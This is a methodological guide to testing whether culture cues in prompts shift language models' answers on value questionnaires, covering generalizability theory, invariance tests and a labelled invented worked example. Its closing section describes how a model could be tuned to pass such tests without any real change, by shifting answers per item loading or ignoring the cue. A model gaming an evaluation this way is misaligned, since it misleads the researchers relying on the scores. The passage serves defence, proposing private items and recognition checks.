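Generalizability theory splits the variation in a set of scores into parts that come from different features of the test. Language testers have long used it to study human raters, and Kishore and Messing apply it to language models. For a culture cue, each answer is a sum of effects:

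answer = average + cue + wording + item + cue × wording + cue × item + wording × item + cue × wording × item + sampling noise

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. The cue × wording term, for example, covers differences between cues that appear only with certain wordings. If the same wordings and items appear under both cues, every effect that does not involve the cue cancels out of the comparison, apart from sampling noise. The error in the average difference between two cues then has this variance:

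error variance = 2 × [σ²(cue × wording)/W + σ²(cue × item)/I + σ²(cue × wording × item)/(W × I) + σ²(noise)/(W × I × R)]

Here W is the number of wordings, I the number of items and R the number of repeats of each prompt. With many cues, the generalizability coefficient shows how reliably the design tells them apart:

coefficient = σ²(cue) / (σ²(cue) + error variance/2)

The number of repeats appears only in the last term, which is sampling noise, so more repeats can't reduce the error from testing a single wording. That term depends on the total number of answers, so a new wording reduces it as much as another repeat does, and also reduces the other errors.

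The table shows three ways to allocate 80 answers per cue. It uses invented variances of 0.02 for cue × wording, 0.045 for cue × item, 0.03 for the three-way interaction and 0.10 for noise.

| Wordings | Items | Repeats | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.14 |

A real difference of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from zero with the first design but fairly clear with the third. Even unlimited repeats would leave the first design's standard error at 0.28.

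In Kishore's simulated data, varying the prompt and model also raised the coefficient more than repeating the same prompt on the same model. One answer from one prompt and one model had a coefficient of 0.74. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four answers spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. By Kishore's formula, unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.80. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365.

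Repeats can also make a test look more reliable than it is. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, a perfect reliability of 1.000. The scores would have matched however bad the model's judgements were. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect and can also change the average answer. In an example from Didenko and colleagues, it moves the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

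The factor that matters most varies between tests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines measurements taken from models' activations and reports a coefficient of 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, but unlimited versions of the surrounding prompt would have raised it to 0.541. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the error variance, while the choice of models to judge the answers contributed 43.8%. Repeats matter more in open-ended tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance to differences between a model's answers to the same prompt.

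A small pilot can therefore show where to spend the budget. It should run at least some prompts more than once, because otherwise the researcher can't separate sampling noise from the three-way interaction. It also needs more than a few wordings. In Kishore's data, the 95% interval for the variance between prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996 with four prompts, and Kishore recommends six to ten prompts.

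The formula treats items as a sample from a larger set of possible questions about obedience. If a researcher wants to know only how the cue affects answers to one particular questionnaire, the cue × item term no longer counts as error. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Using a fixed set gives a more precise result, but that result applies only to those questions.

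The cue × item variance can be a sign of item bias but doesn't prove it, because value shifts and response bias can also produce it. After reverse-scoring, a pure value shift changes items with high loadings more than items with low ones, and a uniform response bias changes forward and reversed items in opposite directions. The invariance tests and reversed items help separate these causes.

A high coefficient doesn't show that the cue changed a value, because a bias that appears with every wording looks like a real effect. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated data, making the models reward longer responses more than human raters did. The reliability and agreement checks all still looked good. Kishore found the bias only by testing directly whether the difference between model and human scores depended on response length.

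### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model endorses obedience more when answering as an Egyptian than as a German. With one prompt and four forward items, the Egyptian answers average 0.90 points higher on a five-point scale.

The researcher then runs a larger test in English with four forward and four reversed items, 12 wordings, random option orders, and 300 personas that each appear under both cues. This requires 57,600 answers, one for each combination of persona, item, wording and cue.

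Averaged over the wordings, the forward items are 0.75 points higher under the Egyptian cue, so 0.15 points of the original difference came from the wording of that one prompt. A smaller run with ten house-number cues produces differences of less than 0.05, so adding an arbitrary sentence can't explain the result.

The reversed items fall by an average of only 0.25 points. Half the difference between the forward and reversed changes gives a value effect of 0.50, and half their sum gives a response bias of 0.25. But these estimates assume that none of the items are biased.

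A factor analysis of the personas' answers gives each item a loading of about 0.8, or −0.8 if reversed. The factor model includes a separate agreement factor, so a uniform response bias does not count as misfit. The comparative fit index (CFI) barely changes when the loadings must be equal under both cues, but falls by 0.05 when the intercepts must also be equal. The largest modification index belongs to an item on obeying religious leaders. That item's score rises by 1.35 points, while the other forward items rise by 0.52, 0.60 and 0.53. The four reversed items fall by 0.22 to 0.28.

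The researcher lets the intercept of the religious item differ and uses the other seven items as anchors. The forward anchors rise by an average of 0.55 points and the reversed ones fall by 0.25, which gives a value effect of 0.40 and a response bias of 0.15. Dividing 0.40 by the loading of 0.8 gives a latent shift of 0.5. The religious item should have risen by 0.55 but rose by 0.80 more than that, and this excess is its item bias. It adds 0.20 to the average of the four forward items.

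| Source of the original difference | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording of the original prompt | 0.15 |
| Response bias | 0.15 |
| Bias on the religious item | 0.20 |
| Value shift | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.90 |

Less than half of the original difference comes from a value shift. The estimated value effect has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 12 wordings, so the 95% interval for its mean is about 0.27 to 0.53. This assumes that the wordings are independent and the seven anchors are unbiased.

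The choice of anchors matters more than the sampling error here. If the researcher used the religious item and the reversed items as anchors, the estimated latent shift would double to 1.0. That would imply a bias of −0.80 in each of the other three forward items, which seems less likely than a bias of +0.80 in one item.

Human data could support treating the religious item as the biased one. A survey of Egyptians and Germans would do so if it found that the seven anchors work similarly in both countries, but that Egyptians score 0.60 points higher on the religious item than their other answers predict.

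As another check, the model plays the same personas and responds to 20 dilemmas in which one action is more obedient. Under each cue, personas one latent unit higher in obedience choose that action 16 percentage points more often, so a latent shift of 0.5 should raise the share of obedient choices by about 8 points. The observed increase is 7 points, with an interval from 4 to 10, so the questionnaire result seems to extend to choices.

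When the researcher repeats the questionnaire in Arabic, the value effect is only 0.15. The English result stands, but it doesn't apply to the model in every language. The researcher can reasonably conclude that, in English and with these personas, the model expresses about half a latent unit more obedience as an Egyptian than as a German. The evaluation doesn't measure whether real Egyptians and Germans differ by that amount.

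*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) offers a useful format for a free-text check. The researchers asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?", and varied the user's country and the language separately. The study took 840 calls. Two language models scored the advice, so a similar check should also include some human ratings.

### Matching results to conclusions

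The table lists the most likely explanation for each pattern of results. Several can apply at once, as in the worked example.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The difference disappears or changes sign with other wordings or option orders | Prompt artifact |
| Placebo cues change the answers as much as culture cues do | Prompt artifact |
| Forward and reversed items rise by the same amount | Response bias |
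| Most items change in line with their loadings, but one or two do not | Value shift, with item bias on the exceptions |
| Some loadings differ between cues | The averages of those items are not comparable |
| All items change in line with their loadings, reversed items change in the opposite direction, and choices change as predicted | Value shift |
| The questionnaire shows a value shift, but choices do not change | Value shift on the questionnaire only, if the choices depend on the value strongly enough to detect a change |
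| The items split into two equal groups that imply different shifts | Cannot be decided without outside evidence about the anchors |
| Only one item measures the value | Cannot be decided between a value shift and item bias |
| Plausible answers to the refused questions could reverse the difference | Cannot be decided |
| The interval includes both zero and a difference large enough to matter | Cannot be decided without more data |

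"Cannot be decided" is a useful result if the report identifies the missing evidence. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues, for example, describe the agreement between their country-specific models and people as unresolved.

### When factor analysis is impossible

One model with a fixed prompt may give almost the same answer every time. The standard deviation of JEV's expected answers across repeated calls averaged 0.03 points on a five-point scale. A researcher can't estimate factor loadings from so little variation, and raising the temperature would not help.

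Personas are the best solution, but a researcher who has too few, or who wants to study a prompt without them, can still compare the items one by one across wordings. If eight items, some of them reversed, all change in the direction expected from a value shift, a general habit of agreeing can't explain the result. Chance would produce it once in 256 times if the items were independent, though similar items usually aren't.

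The researcher can also measure how strongly each item responds to the value by stating the value in the prompt at several levels, from "cares very little about obedience" to "cares a great deal about obedience". If one item's score rises twice as much as another's across these levels, it should also rise about twice as much under a culture cue that changes obedience. A mismatch would suggest item bias. A match is weaker evidence against item bias, since some items may respond strongly only because their wording is similar to the prompt's.

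With one prompt for each cue, a researcher can claim only that the two prompts received different answers. If the difference persists across paraphrases and option orders and is larger than the effect of placebo cues, the researcher can claim that the cue changes answers to these items. If forward and reversed items also change in opposite directions, the researcher can claim that the answers lean more towards obedience on this questionnaire. Estimating the size of a latent value shift also requires equal loadings and enough unbiased anchors. Matching changes in choices extend the claim beyond the questionnaire, and calling the result an accurate simulation requires comparable human data. Even all this evidence would not show that the model's default values have changed.

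### Published proposals and reporting

Lin's workflow is the closest published proposal to this design. In it, researchers must define the claim, validate the instrument, control for other effects of the prompt and account for answers that are not independent. Lin considers measurement invariance inapplicable to a study of a single model, but says it may be necessary when researchers compare scores from "systematically varied prompt populations". A set of personas under two culture cues fits that description. For direct comparisons between models and people, Lin requires equal intercepts or, for ordered answers, equal thresholds.

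Lin (2025) adds in a related review, *From Prompts to Constructs*, that good statistics alone can't show that a score refers to anything in the model. A model can agree that it worries about the future without having anything like human anxiety. This is a serious problem for claims about a model's own traits, but it is less serious for culture cues if researchers define the latent value as something the model expresses in its answers, without claiming that the model holds it.

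Sühr and colleagues go further and call for new tests designed for AI. Such tests might avoid items that make little sense for a model, but they would still need invariance testing, because an item written for models can still work differently under two cues. New items would also have no human baseline until people had answered them.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) puts more weight on whether scores predict behavior. It checks tests of sexism, racism and morality with rephrased items and reversed option orders, then compares the scores with models' behavior on related tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, the scores failed the behavioral comparison. Comparing scores with behavior is a useful addition to invariance testing.

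More general official guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, covers how to design, code, run and debug evaluations that grade answers automatically. It helps researchers run the design, but value items have no correct answer to grade, so researchers also need the tests described here to interpret the results.

Lin's minimum reporting standards include the type of claim, exact prompts, model version, query dates, settings, raw outputs, unit of analysis and rule for when to stop collecting data. A study of culture cues should also report:

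- the difference between cues for every item and every wording, not just the average;
- refusal rates for each item under each cue;
- the loadings, the change in each fit index and the cutoffs used;
- the anchors, the reasons for choosing them and the results with other plausible anchors;
- the human data used for comparison, including their language and year.

Uncertainty estimates should reflect the number of wordings, items and personas, not the total number of answers. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as prompt wording were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Choosing the wordings in advance also matters, because in a study Messing cites, deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

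### Cost and tuning to the test

A full design can require many answers, but researchers can run it in stages. In the worked example, a first stage with ten personas would need 1,920 answers to cover all eight items, 12 wordings and both cues. If the difference disappears, researchers don't need to test 300 personas. If it remains, each of the 300 personas could answer with three randomly chosen wordings instead of 12, which reduces the total from 57,600 answers to 14,400.

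Collecting more data eventually stops being worth the cost. On Messing's safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Asseri and Asseri's study collected 288,000 answers by sending each of 9,600 requests 30 times. Since the repeats were nearly identical, a few would have been enough, and the remaining requests could have been used to test more personas or wordings.

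Publishing an evaluation also lets developers train models to pass it. A developer could train a model to shift its answer to every obedience item in proportion to that item's loading, and so pass the scalar test without changing how the model gives advice. A model could pass even more easily by ignoring the culture cue. Invariance is therefore a poor training target on its own.

Training on survey data can make this worse. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on surveys can erase differences between cultures. It also shows how test questions can leak into personas. The personas included summary scores for secular and self-expression values, which were calculated partly from two of the six test questions, so the researchers recalculated their main results using only the other four.

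Private items make it harder to tune a model to the test. Researchers can also check whether a model recognizes the items by giving it both well-known ones and new ones with the same meaning. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses this approach for classic psychology experiments. Its prompts either name the experiment or present it as a routine task, and they use either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. If a culture cue raised obedience scores on the famous items but not on the new ones, the model might be recalling published survey results. The difference could also arise because the new items measure obedience less well, so researchers should first test them on people or check that scores change when a persona's stated obedience changes.

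Using several wordings makes it harder to get a good score by exploiting one prompt. In Messing's analysis of a chatbot ranking, a better-designed evaluation reduced the possible range of such gaming by about 43%. Varying the wording can't prevent a developer from training on the items themselves, so some items need to stay private and change over time. A few should stay the same so researchers can compare a new model with an older one.
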